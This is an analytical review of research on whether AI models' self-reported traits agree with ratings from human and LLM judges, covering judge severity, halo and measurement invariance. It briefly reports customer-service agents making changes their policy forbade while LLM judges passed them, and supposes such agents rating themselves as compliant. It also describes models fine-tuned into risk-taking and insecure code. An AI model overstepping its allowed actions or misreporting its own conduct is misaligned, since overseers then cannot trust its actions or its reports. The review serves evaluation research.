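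Counting these choices would give every character the same overall total, so a higher score on one trait would always mean lower scores elsewhere. Okada and colleagues instead used an item response model in which each answer depends on the difference in how well the two statements fit the character. Only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant in this format. The average effect size fell for every model, usually to 0.5 or less, but the estimated personalities mostly still correlated with the assigned ones at 0.50 or more.

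Some of that improvement may come from noise. The paired format collects 30 answers instead of 60, and noisier estimates increase the standard deviation in the denominator of $d_z$, which lowers $d_z$. The instruction to make a good impression also tests how much a format allows flattering answers, so the results don't measure how much models flatter themselves without being asked.

Desirability can also vary between items within a construct. Declining ambiguous requests may sound unhelpful, while staying within instructions sounds good. A model biased toward desirable answers might then understate item A and overstate item D, and both items would show DIF relative to evaluators who counted what it did.

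### Severity and halo in ratings

Evaluators have their own biases, and some can be much harsher than others. In Sunkavalli's study, twelve LLM judges scored the same Brazilian essays out of 1000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. But every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity.

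A judge's severity can change when a developer updates it. Scores for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. If a developer rated last year's models with the older version and this year's with the newer one, the new models could seem worse when only the judge had changed.

A fixed correction reduces judges' error only modestly. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average offset from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it, which lowered the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays.

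Severity may also depend on the quality of the work. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than the human reference, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because essays with very high human scores include some that the human rater happened to overrate. In a fairer check, using English essays with two independent human raters, the judges still compressed the scale on two of four essay sets, but not on a third, and on the fourth the pattern reversed. In the measurement model, compression corresponds to a lower loading, which adding the same amount to every score cannot correct.

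Halo occurs when an evaluator's overall impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. Suppose a model's true profile on items A to D is 2.0, 4.5, 2.0 and 4.5, and its self-report is accurate. An evaluator forms an overall impression of 3.25 and moves each rating halfway towards it, giving 2.6, 3.9, 2.6 and 3.9. The totals still match, but the evaluator's ratings are about 0.6 points too high on A and C and 0.6 too low on B and D. If most chatbots have this kind of profile, evaluators' halo will produce differential item functioning (DIF) in all four items.

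Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores for different qualities after removing the essay's overall level and the judge's severity. Sunkavalli regards the comparison between LLM judges and people as unresolved. The LLM judges averaged 0.26 on Brazilian essays, higher than the 0.15 for trained people on English ones, but they showed less halo than people when both scored the same qualities of the same English essays. The LLM judges' median was 0.19 on one set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on another, where the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The evidence for a remedy is clearer, since asking for each quality in a separate call roughly halved the cheaper judges' median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

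### When severity differs between scales

An evaluator can be lenient on one item and accurate on the next. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts and four LLM judges score 18 simulated counselling sessions on five scales from 1 to 5. The sessions were in Japanese, with one AI system playing the counsellor and another the client. One scale, "softening sustain talk", covers how well the counsellor responds when a client argues against changing.

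| Judge's mean score minus the experts' | Overall quality | Softening sustain talk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | +1.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | +1.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | +0.93 |
| Fable 5 | +1.37 | +0.99 |

All four judges scored these two scales higher than the experts did. On the other three, the gap with the experts depended on the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 was within 0.1 points of the experts on partnership and on encouraging the client to talk about change, so subtracting its 1.17-point leniency on overall quality from every scale would put those two scores more than a point below the experts'. This is DIF between two kinds of evaluator, and a self-report that matched the experts on every scale would also show DIF when compared with the judge.

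The experts were not trained together on how to use the scales, and Kiuchi and colleagues treat the average of their ratings as a professional standard that may contain errors. The judges were more lenient than these experts, whereas eleven of the twelve judges in the essay study were stricter than people, so a judge's severity on one task does not reliably predict its severity on another.

### What an evaluator can see

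Even a fair evaluator who shows no halo effect can rate only what the transcripts contain. Funder (1995), in *On the Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, divides an accurate judgment into four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait, and the judge must be in a position to observe it, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To rate a model accurately on "tends to ask before acting", an evaluator therefore needs a transcript of a task with missing information, and must also notice the gap and recognise that the model should have asked about it.

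*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compares the accuracy of self-ratings and friends' ratings for different traits. People tend to know more than others do about their own less visible traits, such as anxiety, because they have access to their thoughts and feelings. Friends tend to be better judges of highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because the wish to look good distorts self-ratings. Both do about equally well on traits that are easy to see and not very evaluative, such as talkativeness.

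The caution items describe behaviour that is visible and evaluative, at least for an AI model that has learned that good assistants are careful. By Vazire's reasoning, evaluators should be the better source for these items if the transcripts contain situations that call for caution. For hidden tendencies, the advantage people have in rating themselves may not carry over to AI models. A person filling in a questionnaire can remember what they did and felt, while a language model that gets one item in a new conversation has no record of its earlier behaviour to consult.

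### Evaluators who measure different things

Access to different evidence can lead evaluators to use one word for different attributes. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this with τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines and shops. The AI agent talks to a customer and can change a database, for example by cancelling a booking, but it must follow a written policy. Im scored 2,160 of these conversations as passes or failures in four ways:

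- **Benchmark scoring** compares the final database and the agent's required actions with a stored correct answer.
- **An LLM judge**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and the list of tool calls.
- **A judge with the policy** is the same model with the policy document added.
- **A write check** only compares whether the agent changed the database with whether the task called for a change.

The LLM judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. Because this judge passed about 96% of all conversations, it would repeat its own verdict about 90% of the time by chance and agree with the benchmark about 53% of the time. So the judge was fairly consistent, but its verdicts had almost no relation to the benchmark's.

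Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations on three questions. The table gives each method's agreement with the final human labels, weighted to represent all 2,160:

| Method | Was the task handled correctly? | Did the agent follow the policy? | Was it right to change, or not change, the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
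| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Write check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

A developer could call any of these methods a measure of success. Benchmark scoring follows the human labels on task handling and data changes, but on policy it does no better than always answering "yes". The LLM judge is close to that baseline on all three questions. Its ratings may depend on something else, such as how smoothly the conversation ended, but with so few failures it is hard to tell.

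The labelled sample included 11 conversations in which the agent made a change that the policy forbade. Both versions of the judge passed all 11, while benchmark scoring and the write check failed all of them. Im attributes the disagreement between methods to the information each can access. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge with the policy had both the rule and the record of the change. The strongest model, judging without the policy, still passed 6 of the 11. With the policy, it passed none, but it also failed most of the conversations that people had labelled correct.

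The human standard is also uncertain, especially on policy. The two annotators, one of whom was Im, discussed their criteria and labelled the policy question again, after which their Cohen's kappa was only 0.31.

A judge like this could produce false agreement with self-reports. An agent that has cancelled bookings without permission might still give itself a 5 for staying within its instructions. If the judge sees nothing wrong in any transcript and also gives a 5, the two scores match.

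### Influences that both sources share

Self-reports and ratings are most likely to agree in this way when the same influences act on both. One such influence could be a learned idea of what AI assistants are like. Its effect would count as part of the trait in the trait-reputation-identity model, and adding more judges with the same learned idea would not reduce the effect.

A model that rates its own output is the clearest case for concern. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) studied a common way of simulating surveys, in which a model writes an answer in words and then converts it to a number from 1 to 5. Pichardo compares this to asking students to grade their own exams. The alternative was to use an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts have similar meanings. This method compares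 each written answer with five sample statements, one for each point on the scale, and gives the most weight to the closest ones.

In an experiment with 345 cases, the error variance was 0.21 for a language model's ratings and 0.87 for the embedding method. The language model's errors also leaned in one direction. For text that Claude had written, the error variance was almost the same whether GPT-4o or Claude rated it, with a ratio of 0.93. Vera Pichardo concludes that the narrow spread of errors is a general property of language models and doesn't come from a model rating its own text.

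A more accurate rater would also tend to have a small error variance. On 69 test answers with known ratings, Claude gave the exact rating 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%, compared with 65–67% for the embedding method. The small variance by itself is therefore weak evidence of bias, and the lean in one direction is the greater concern.

The comparison with GPT-4o addresses only influences specific to one model family. Contreras does not allow a judge to score models from its own developer, but this rule has the same limit, because a judge and a model from different developers may still have learned the same description of a careful assistant.

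Researchers can look for that shared description by giving LLM judges transcripts with no evidence about an item, such as a conversation about recipes when the item is "tends to stay within its instructions". If the judges cannot answer "no opportunity", any consistent rating must come from what they already expect of AI systems. When those ratings resemble the models' average self-report on the same item, agreement on real transcripts is weaker evidence that either source measures the behaviour. Human raters may have similar expectations, so they should rate the same transcripts.

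## What direct comparisons in language models have found

Contreras's study can be used to check for such shared influences because it has self-reports, human ratings and LLM judges' ratings of the same 25 models. Of the 300 self-report items, 240 asked the model to rate its agreement from 1 to 5, and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. Factor analysis reduced the 240 agreement items to 100, grouped into five scales. The table gives the correlations across models between each pair of sources. The last column gives the correlation between self-reports and human ratings, corrected for unreliability.

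| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and humans, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
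| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and LLM judges agree fairly well, so the models differ in ways that a reader can see. The models' self-reports mostly don't reflect those differences. The mean correlation between self-reports and human ratings is 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

Self-reports and human ratings differ most clearly on guardedness, the construct closest to caution. Their correlation is −0.14, and noise in the human ratings is a poor explanation because those ratings are more reliable for guardedness than for any other construct. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.98 standard deviations below the mean for guardedness, while people rated it slightly above. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below the mean, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above.

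Verbosity is a partial exception. Across 25 models, the interval for the correlation between self-reports and human ratings includes zero (−0.18 to 0.70), but when Contreras calculated the correlation separately for each of the 20 user messages, verbosity was the only scale with a reliably positive average (0.22). Self-reported verbosity correlates at only 0.12 with word count but at 0.35 with how often a model offers further help, so people may be responding to unrequested additions rather than length.

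### What the self-report scales contain

Contreras concludes that self-description and open-ended behaviour are largely decoupled in current models. The retained items suggest another explanation for at least part of this gap. Agreeing with any of the 29 items on the responsiveness scale lowers the score. One item describes treating the user's instructions as a starting point, and another describes following them exactly as stated. A model that agrees with both loses points twice, even though they contradict each other.

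The same thing happens on three other scales. Agreeing with any of the 26 deference items lowers the deference score, while agreeing with any of the 16 guardedness items or 10 boldness items raises the score on that scale. A model's boldness score therefore rises when it agrees with an item about stating things "plainly without qualifying language" and also when it agrees with one about adding reminders that individual situations differ.

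Contreras wrote about half of the original items in the reverse direction, but factor analysis groups items by how their scores rise and fall together. If models differ a lot in how readily they agree with statements, contradictory items can end up in one group. A scale built from that group has no items that cancel the tendency to agree.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, had the lowest responsiveness score (1.49) and the highest verbosity score (4.35). The responsiveness score means that its average answer to those 29 items was 4.51, close to "strongly agree". One of those items is about giving the shortest answer that fully addresses the question, while one on the verbosity scale is about giving more background than the user asked for.

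A general tendency to agree can't fully explain the results, because it would make the average answers on all the scales rise and fall together, and several pairs of scales are only weakly related. Contreras reports gaps of at most 0.22 points between forward and reverse items within a scale, but acknowledges that a habit of agreeing may inflate the scales' reliability. A small average gap is only weak evidence against such a habit, since opposite biases can cancel out.

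Correcting for unreliability doesn't solve this problem. The correction for self-reports uses their stability across runs, which is at least 0.965 on every scale. A model that always agrees is perfectly stable, so the correction counts its bias as signal.

Contreras has released the data needed for a fairer test. The original pool contains 20 statements about refusing requests, about half of them reverse-keyed. A balanced score from those 20 might correlate better with ratings of guardedness. If it did not, the case for decoupling would be stronger.

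The scale and the ratings also differ in content. Only six of the 16 guardedness items concern refusing requests or being wary of them. The others include being functional rather than personable and relying on standard references. A model even counts as guarded if it agrees that it spends more time on what is likely to happen than on what could go wrong. People rated a single statement that covers only holding back, and a model can be impersonal and conventional without holding back.

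Self-reports also disagreed with each other. Contreras compared two kinds of self-report, agreement items and scenario items, on the same 12 topics, such as refusal and hedging. The average correlation across models was −0.07, so models that scored higher on one kind did not tend to score higher on the other. Some of the gap between self-reports and ratings may therefore come from the format of the questions.

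### Messages that give the behaviour a chance to occur

Each of the 20 user messages targeted one of the five constructs, but the main analysis averaged across all 20. Four messages were written to invite guarded behaviour, and the other 16 gave a model less reason to hold back. When Contreras used only those four, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated guardedness rose from −0.14 to 0.35 (interval −0.05 to 0.62), and it was positive for each of the four messages.

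This would make sense if self-reported guardedness concerned situations that call for caution, but the evidence is weak. Each model had only six to nine relevant ratings on average, and the result isn't significant after correcting for testing five scales. In the same analysis, the responsiveness correlation became negative (−0.42), but the human ratings of responsiveness had a reliability of about zero. Contreras treats both results as hypotheses for later work. A larger set of messages about ambiguous or risky requests would test the first one directly.

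### The single-common-factor bound

On responsiveness, self-reports correlate at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings, although the judges' ratings correlate with the human ratings at 0.59. This raises the question of whether one construct can produce all three correlations.

Suppose it can, and let $\lambda_I$, $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_J$ be the standardised loadings of the self-report instrument, the humans and the judges. None is negative. If the sources share nothing except the construct, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings:

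$$r_{IH} = \lambda_I\lambda_H \qquad r_{IJ} = \lambda_I\lambda_J \qquad r_{HJ} = \lambda_H\lambda_J$$

Multiplying the last two gives

$$r_{IJ}\,r_{HJ} = \lambda_I\lambda_H\,\lambda_J^2 = r_{IH}\,\lambda_J^2$$

A standardised loading can't exceed 1, so $\lambda_J^2$ can't either, and therefore

$$r_{IH} \ge r_{IJ}\,r_{HJ}$$

If self-reports, judges' ratings and people's ratings all reflect a single factor, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings must be at least the product of the other two correlations. For responsiveness, that product is 0.32, but the observed correlation is 0.18. A single factor could produce these numbers only if it explained about 180% of the variance in the judges' ratings, which is impossible.

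This shortfall could come from something that self-reports and LLM judges share but people don't, such as a learned idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Noisy human ratings can't explain it. Noise lowers $\lambda_H$, which appears once on each side of the inequality, so both sides shrink by the same factor.

Even if the true correlation between self-reports and human ratings were 0.32, a sample of 25 independent models would produce 0.18 or less about a quarter of the time. When Contreras resampled the models, the 95% interval for the difference ran from a shortfall of 0.36 to a surplus of 0.07, so a single factor remains possible. If the true shortfall is 0.14, a study would need roughly 120 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.

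Contreras also found that the correlations of 0.53 and 0.18 differ significantly (p = 0.042). This is weaker evidence against a single construct than it may appear, because one factor can produce two unequal correlations if the human ratings contain more noise, and people rated far fewer responses than the judges did. The difference also wouldn't remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across five scales.

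If self-reports and judges' ratings share an influence, it is not a simple preference for length or formatting, because the correlation between them was 0.67 after Contreras adjusted for word count, markdown formatting and exclamation marks. However, the judges' verbosity ratings correlate with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

An earlier version of the analysis formally rejected a single factor and found a positive correlation for guardedness. Both results disappeared when Contreras corrected an error in scoring items keyed in the opposite direction from the rest of their scale. With so few models, scoring a few items in the wrong direction can change the conclusion.

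Passing the test wouldn't show that self-reports measure the construct either, because the bound still holds when $\lambda_I$ is zero and both sides are therefore zero. Guardedness is close to this case, since people and judges agree with each other and the self-report is nearly unrelated to both.

### Self-reports and ratings of simulated students

Another approach is to assign a trait to a character and check whether self-reports and evaluators' ratings both reflect it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five language models play students with high, moderate or low levels of symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For a default character, the only instruction was "You are a student."

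In the first experiment, each character described a typical school day and then completed a self-report questionnaire. Three LLM judges, who did not see the character's instructions, read the description and completed the observer version of the questionnaire. Total scores on both versions range from 0 to 36. In the second experiment, each character chatted with a friend played by another model. The table shows mean totals for the school-day descriptions and for the first three turns of the unscripted chats.

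| Character | Description: self-report | Description: judges | Chat: self-report | Chat: judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30.2 | 21.1 | 27.9 | 16.0 |
| Moderate | 18.0 | 16.6 | 16.2 | 12.3 |
| Low | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Default | 18.2 | 4.4 | 18.0 | 2.9 |

Default and moderate characters have almost the same self-report total, but the judges give them very different totals. No conversion table could turn self-report totals into the judges' totals, because a self-report of 18 would have to become about 17 for one group and about 4 for the other.

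The comparison in the first experiment is partly unfair. Characters with an assigned symptom level, even a low one, were told to show how ADHD affected their thoughts and relationships. Default characters were asked only to describe a typical day, so they had less reason to mention symptoms. But the gap also appears in the chats, where all characters had the same task. Default characters reported slightly more symptoms there than characters assigned moderate symptoms, yet received much lower ratings.

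The default total may have little to do with ADHD. The questionnaire has 12 relevant items scored from 0 to 3, so 18 is the middle of the range. A model with no information about its character could reach that total by giving middling answers to everything, or by endorsing complaints common to students and rejecting the rest. The moderate characters' descriptions, by contrast, give a reason for similar totals. Answers to individual items could distinguish these explanations.

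Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe the two questionnaires as parallel but don't publish item-level results. A commercial licence prevents them from printing the items, so readers can't check from the appendix whether the 12 relevant ones match one to one.

The appendix lists different answer labels for the self-reports and the ratings. A self-report of 3 means "Very much / Frequently", while a rating of 3 means "Completely true; Very often/Always". A character must answer "never" to score 0, but judges can also give 0 for "rarely". Both differences could lower the judges' totals for the same behaviour. They make the mean levels hard to compare, but they can't explain why the gap between self-report and ratings is 13.8 points for default characters and 1.4 for moderate ones.

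The judges' scoring seems less of a concern. Five psychologists rated 20 of the workplace descriptions from a parallel version of the experiment, and the agreement ICC between their ratings and the LLM judges' was 0.95. The psychologists and the LLM judges therefore scored the descriptions similarly, though this doesn't show that the characters resemble people with ADHD.

### Why ratings fell while self-reports held

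The chats lasted nine turns. After every three turns, the character answered the questionnaire again, and the judges rated only the latest three turns. For characters with high symptom levels, the mean self-report barely changed, from 27.9 to 28.0, while the mean rating fell from 16.0 to 12.0. Ratings of characters with moderate levels fell by 2.8 points.

The models may have gradually stopped acting inattentive while still describing themselves that way. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest instead that the later parts of a chat give the character fewer chances to show the trait. For example, a student who has moved on from homework to weekend plans may say little about attention or organisation. The questionnaire covers those topics every time, but the judges can rate only what appears in the chat.

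Agreement among the judges also fell in the unscripted chats, from an ICC of 0.80 in the first segment to 0.63 in the last. The judges may have had less evidence for their ratings, or the characters may have begun to behave more alike, which also lowers an ICC.

The scripted version repeatedly returned the conversation to the trait, with questions about a long lecture, group work and homework, and two follow-up questions on each. Ratings of high-symptom characters then fell by 0.1 points, a fall 97% smaller than in the unscripted version. The workplace version showed the same pattern, with falls of 3.0 points unscripted and 0.1 scripted.

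This result fits the explanation that opportunities matter, but the characters in scripted chats were also told to answer consistently with their ADHD symptoms. That instruction alone might have sustained the behaviour. A cleaner experiment would include the instruction in both kinds of chat or in neither.

The stability of the self-reports is also less informative than it looks, because the instructions included the character's description throughout, and a model could give steady answers by drawing on the same text each time. Self-reports from a deployed chatbot with no such description might not be as stable.

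### Self-reports and observers of the same characters

Huang and Hadfi gave each of their 100 GPT-4o characters a level from 1 to 6 on the five broad personality traits, expressed as adjectives such as "timid" or "silent". This makes it possible to compare both sources with the personality the character was supposed to have. The following rank correlations are from the preprint:

| Correlation | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
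|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned level and self-report | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Assigned level and observers | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Human ratings and self-report | −0.25 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Human ratings and observers | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The self-reports follow the assigned personality almost perfectly, probably because the description is in the prompt. GPT-4o can easily respond to a statement like "I am the life of the party" when the prompt has just described it as timid. The match shows that GPT-4o can translate a list of adjectives into questionnaire answers. Huang and Hadfi take a similar view, that the self-reports reflect the instructions more than the characters' conduct.

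Observers' ratings match human ratings better than self-reports do on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while self-reports match marginally better on conscientiousness and extraversion. The human comparison includes only 16 sets of ratings, so each correlation is very uncertain. For openness, a correlation of −0.25 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.66 to 0.28. The human raters also read conversations between the character and its observers, which gave them evidence that the self-report lacked. Some of the observers' advantage could come from having read the same kind of material.

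In absolute terms, the observers' ratings were closer to human ratings than the self-reports were on every trait. Self-reports differed from human ratings by an average of 0.91 to 1.44 points on the 5-point scale, while observers' ratings differed by 0.38 to 0.84. A developer choosing a substitute for human ratings of these characters would have reason to prefer the observers, even for extraversion, where the two sources rank the characters about equally well.

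Self-reports also agreed strongly with observers' ratings. With enough observers per character, the correlation reached about 0.65 for openness, 0.90 for conscientiousness and 0.85 for the other three traits. Huang and Hadfi conclude in the published version that adding observers helps up to about five to seven observers.

These correlations are far higher than any in Contreras's study, but they mostly reflect the shared description. If the assigned level were the only link between the two sources on conscientiousness, the expected correlation would be about 0.95 × 0.85, or 0.81. For openness, the same calculation gives 0.53. The observed values are somewhat higher, perhaps because the rest of the character's personality also affects both sources.

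Mean scores differed most on agreeableness, where observers scored the characters 0.91 points higher than the characters scored themselves. The difference was 0.39 points on conscientiousness and at most 0.2 on the other traits. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 showed the same main pattern, as did GPT-4o when the researchers reworded the prompts or reversed the answer scale.

Huang and Hadfi describe this as a systematic bias in the self-reports and suggest that training a model to please users may cause it. Their own example suggests instead that the self-report matched the assigned role but the behaviour was too polite for it. A character called Ethan, who was assigned the lowest possible agreeableness, rated himself 1.7, while the observers gave him 3.0. In the printed conversation, Ethan is hesitant and unadventurous, but he apologises for not being more helpful and accepts his mentor's suggestion.

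So training may have affected the acting more than the self-description. A developer might reduce the gap by adjusting the self-report scores if they were biased, but not if the model accurately describes a disagreeable character and then can't sustain that role in the conversations.

Huang and Hadfi report that an earlier study, by Zou and colleagues in 2024, found weak correlations among chatbots' self-reports, users' perceptions of the chatbots and the quality of the interaction.

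### Self-reports and behavioural tasks

Some researchers use scores from behavioural tasks instead of evaluators' ratings. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to human personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks testing tendencies such as risk-taking and sycophancy. The self-reported traits did not reliably predict the behaviour, and the associations found often differed from those in people. Assigning a persona moved the questionnaire answers in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour in the tasks.

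This seems to conflict with the multi-observer study, where assigned personalities strongly affected observers' ratings. The results may differ because the methods record different things. An instruction to be timid readily changes how a model talks to a friend, and observers can notice that from a few lines. A task with a fixed set of choices records only what the model chooses, not its tone. If a developer cares about which actions a model takes, the task is the more relevant test.

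A weak association with one task isn't decisive, though. In people, too, a broad trait such as conscientiousness predicts average behaviour across many situations much better than it predicts a single laboratory choice. The comparison also depends on a theory, drawn from research on people, of which trait should affect which task. A questionnaire item about the specific behaviour in the task would be a fairer test of whether a model can describe what it does.

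### Models that describe behaviour they were trained into

The most favourable evidence comes from experiments that change a model's behaviour and then ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on multiple-choice decisions in which the right answer was always the riskier option. The training examples never described this pattern. When the researchers asked the model about its attitude to risk, it gave a more risk-seeking description of itself than a version trained on the safer options gave of itself. Across models with different training mixtures, those that reported a greater appetite for risk also tended to take more risks.

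The researchers changed the model's behaviour without supplying any text that described it, and the self-report changed too. This is close to the experiment needed to test validity under the causal account.

Another experiment in the study makes it less likely that the model's self-reports came entirely from a general preference for bold-sounding answers, learned in training and then applied to questions about itself. A model trained to write insecure code, with no labels saying that the code was insecure, said that the code it writes is insecure. A preference for bold options would not produce that answer. The model may be recognising the kind of text it now tends to write, without anything like a person's memory of past conduct, but its self-report would still be accurate.

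It is unclear how far this extends to ordinary chatbots. The researchers trained one consistent habit into each model, and the resulting differences were large. Contreras's 25 models differ in many smaller ways, and the training that produced those differences also taught the models how to talk about themselves. A model might be able to report one dominant habit and still be unable to judge correctly how it compares with two dozen fairly similar systems.

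Models' stated preferences also correlated reliably with their choices in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025), though more so for some models and conditions than others. Tagliabue and Dung, who were studying whether welfare could be measured in AI systems, compared what models said they preferred with what they chose when moving around a virtual environment and selecting conversation topics.

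The same study gave models a well-being questionnaire that covered matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. The answers changed when the researchers altered the prompt in ways that should not have affected the meaning. The stated preferences may have fared better partly because a preference for one topic over another has a matching choice that anyone can observe, while a sense of purpose has no such obvious counterpart. The correlation between stated preferences and choices doesn't show that a model has experiences or that satisfying its preferences is good for it.

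### Rank order, mean level, stability and items

These studies answer different questions about the two sources, which is why their results can look contradictory.

| Question | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do both sources rank systems alike? | Contreras | Barely: mean correlation of 0.09 with human ratings across 25 models |
| | Huang and Hadfi | Yes: about 0.65 to 0.90 with LLM observers across 100 characters |
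| | Betley and colleagues | Yes: reported and actual risk-taking correlate across specially trained models |
| Are the mean levels equal? | Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | No: default characters score 18.2 in self-reports and 4.4 in ratings |
| | Huang and Hadfi | No for agreeableness, where observers score 0.91 points higher; differences on three traits are small |
| Are both equally stable over a conversation? | Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | No in unscripted chats, nearly so in scripted ones |
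| Does each item work alike in both sources? | None | Untested |

Self-reports ranked systems much as evaluators did when researchers had created the differences themselves, through a description in the prompt or a consistent habit in the training data. The rankings agreed poorly across released models, whose differences nobody had designed. High correlations from role-play are therefore little help to a developer who wants to compare existing products.

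The mean-level results are harder to interpret without tests of individual items. A general explanation such as politeness would be reasonable for the 0.91-point gap on agreeableness if observers scored every agreeableness item about 0.9 points higher. But if the whole gap came from a few items about insulting people or showing no concern for them, GPT-4o might be refusing to act out those behaviours while playing the rest of the role faithfully. Huang and Hadfi report only the averages, which would be the same in both cases.
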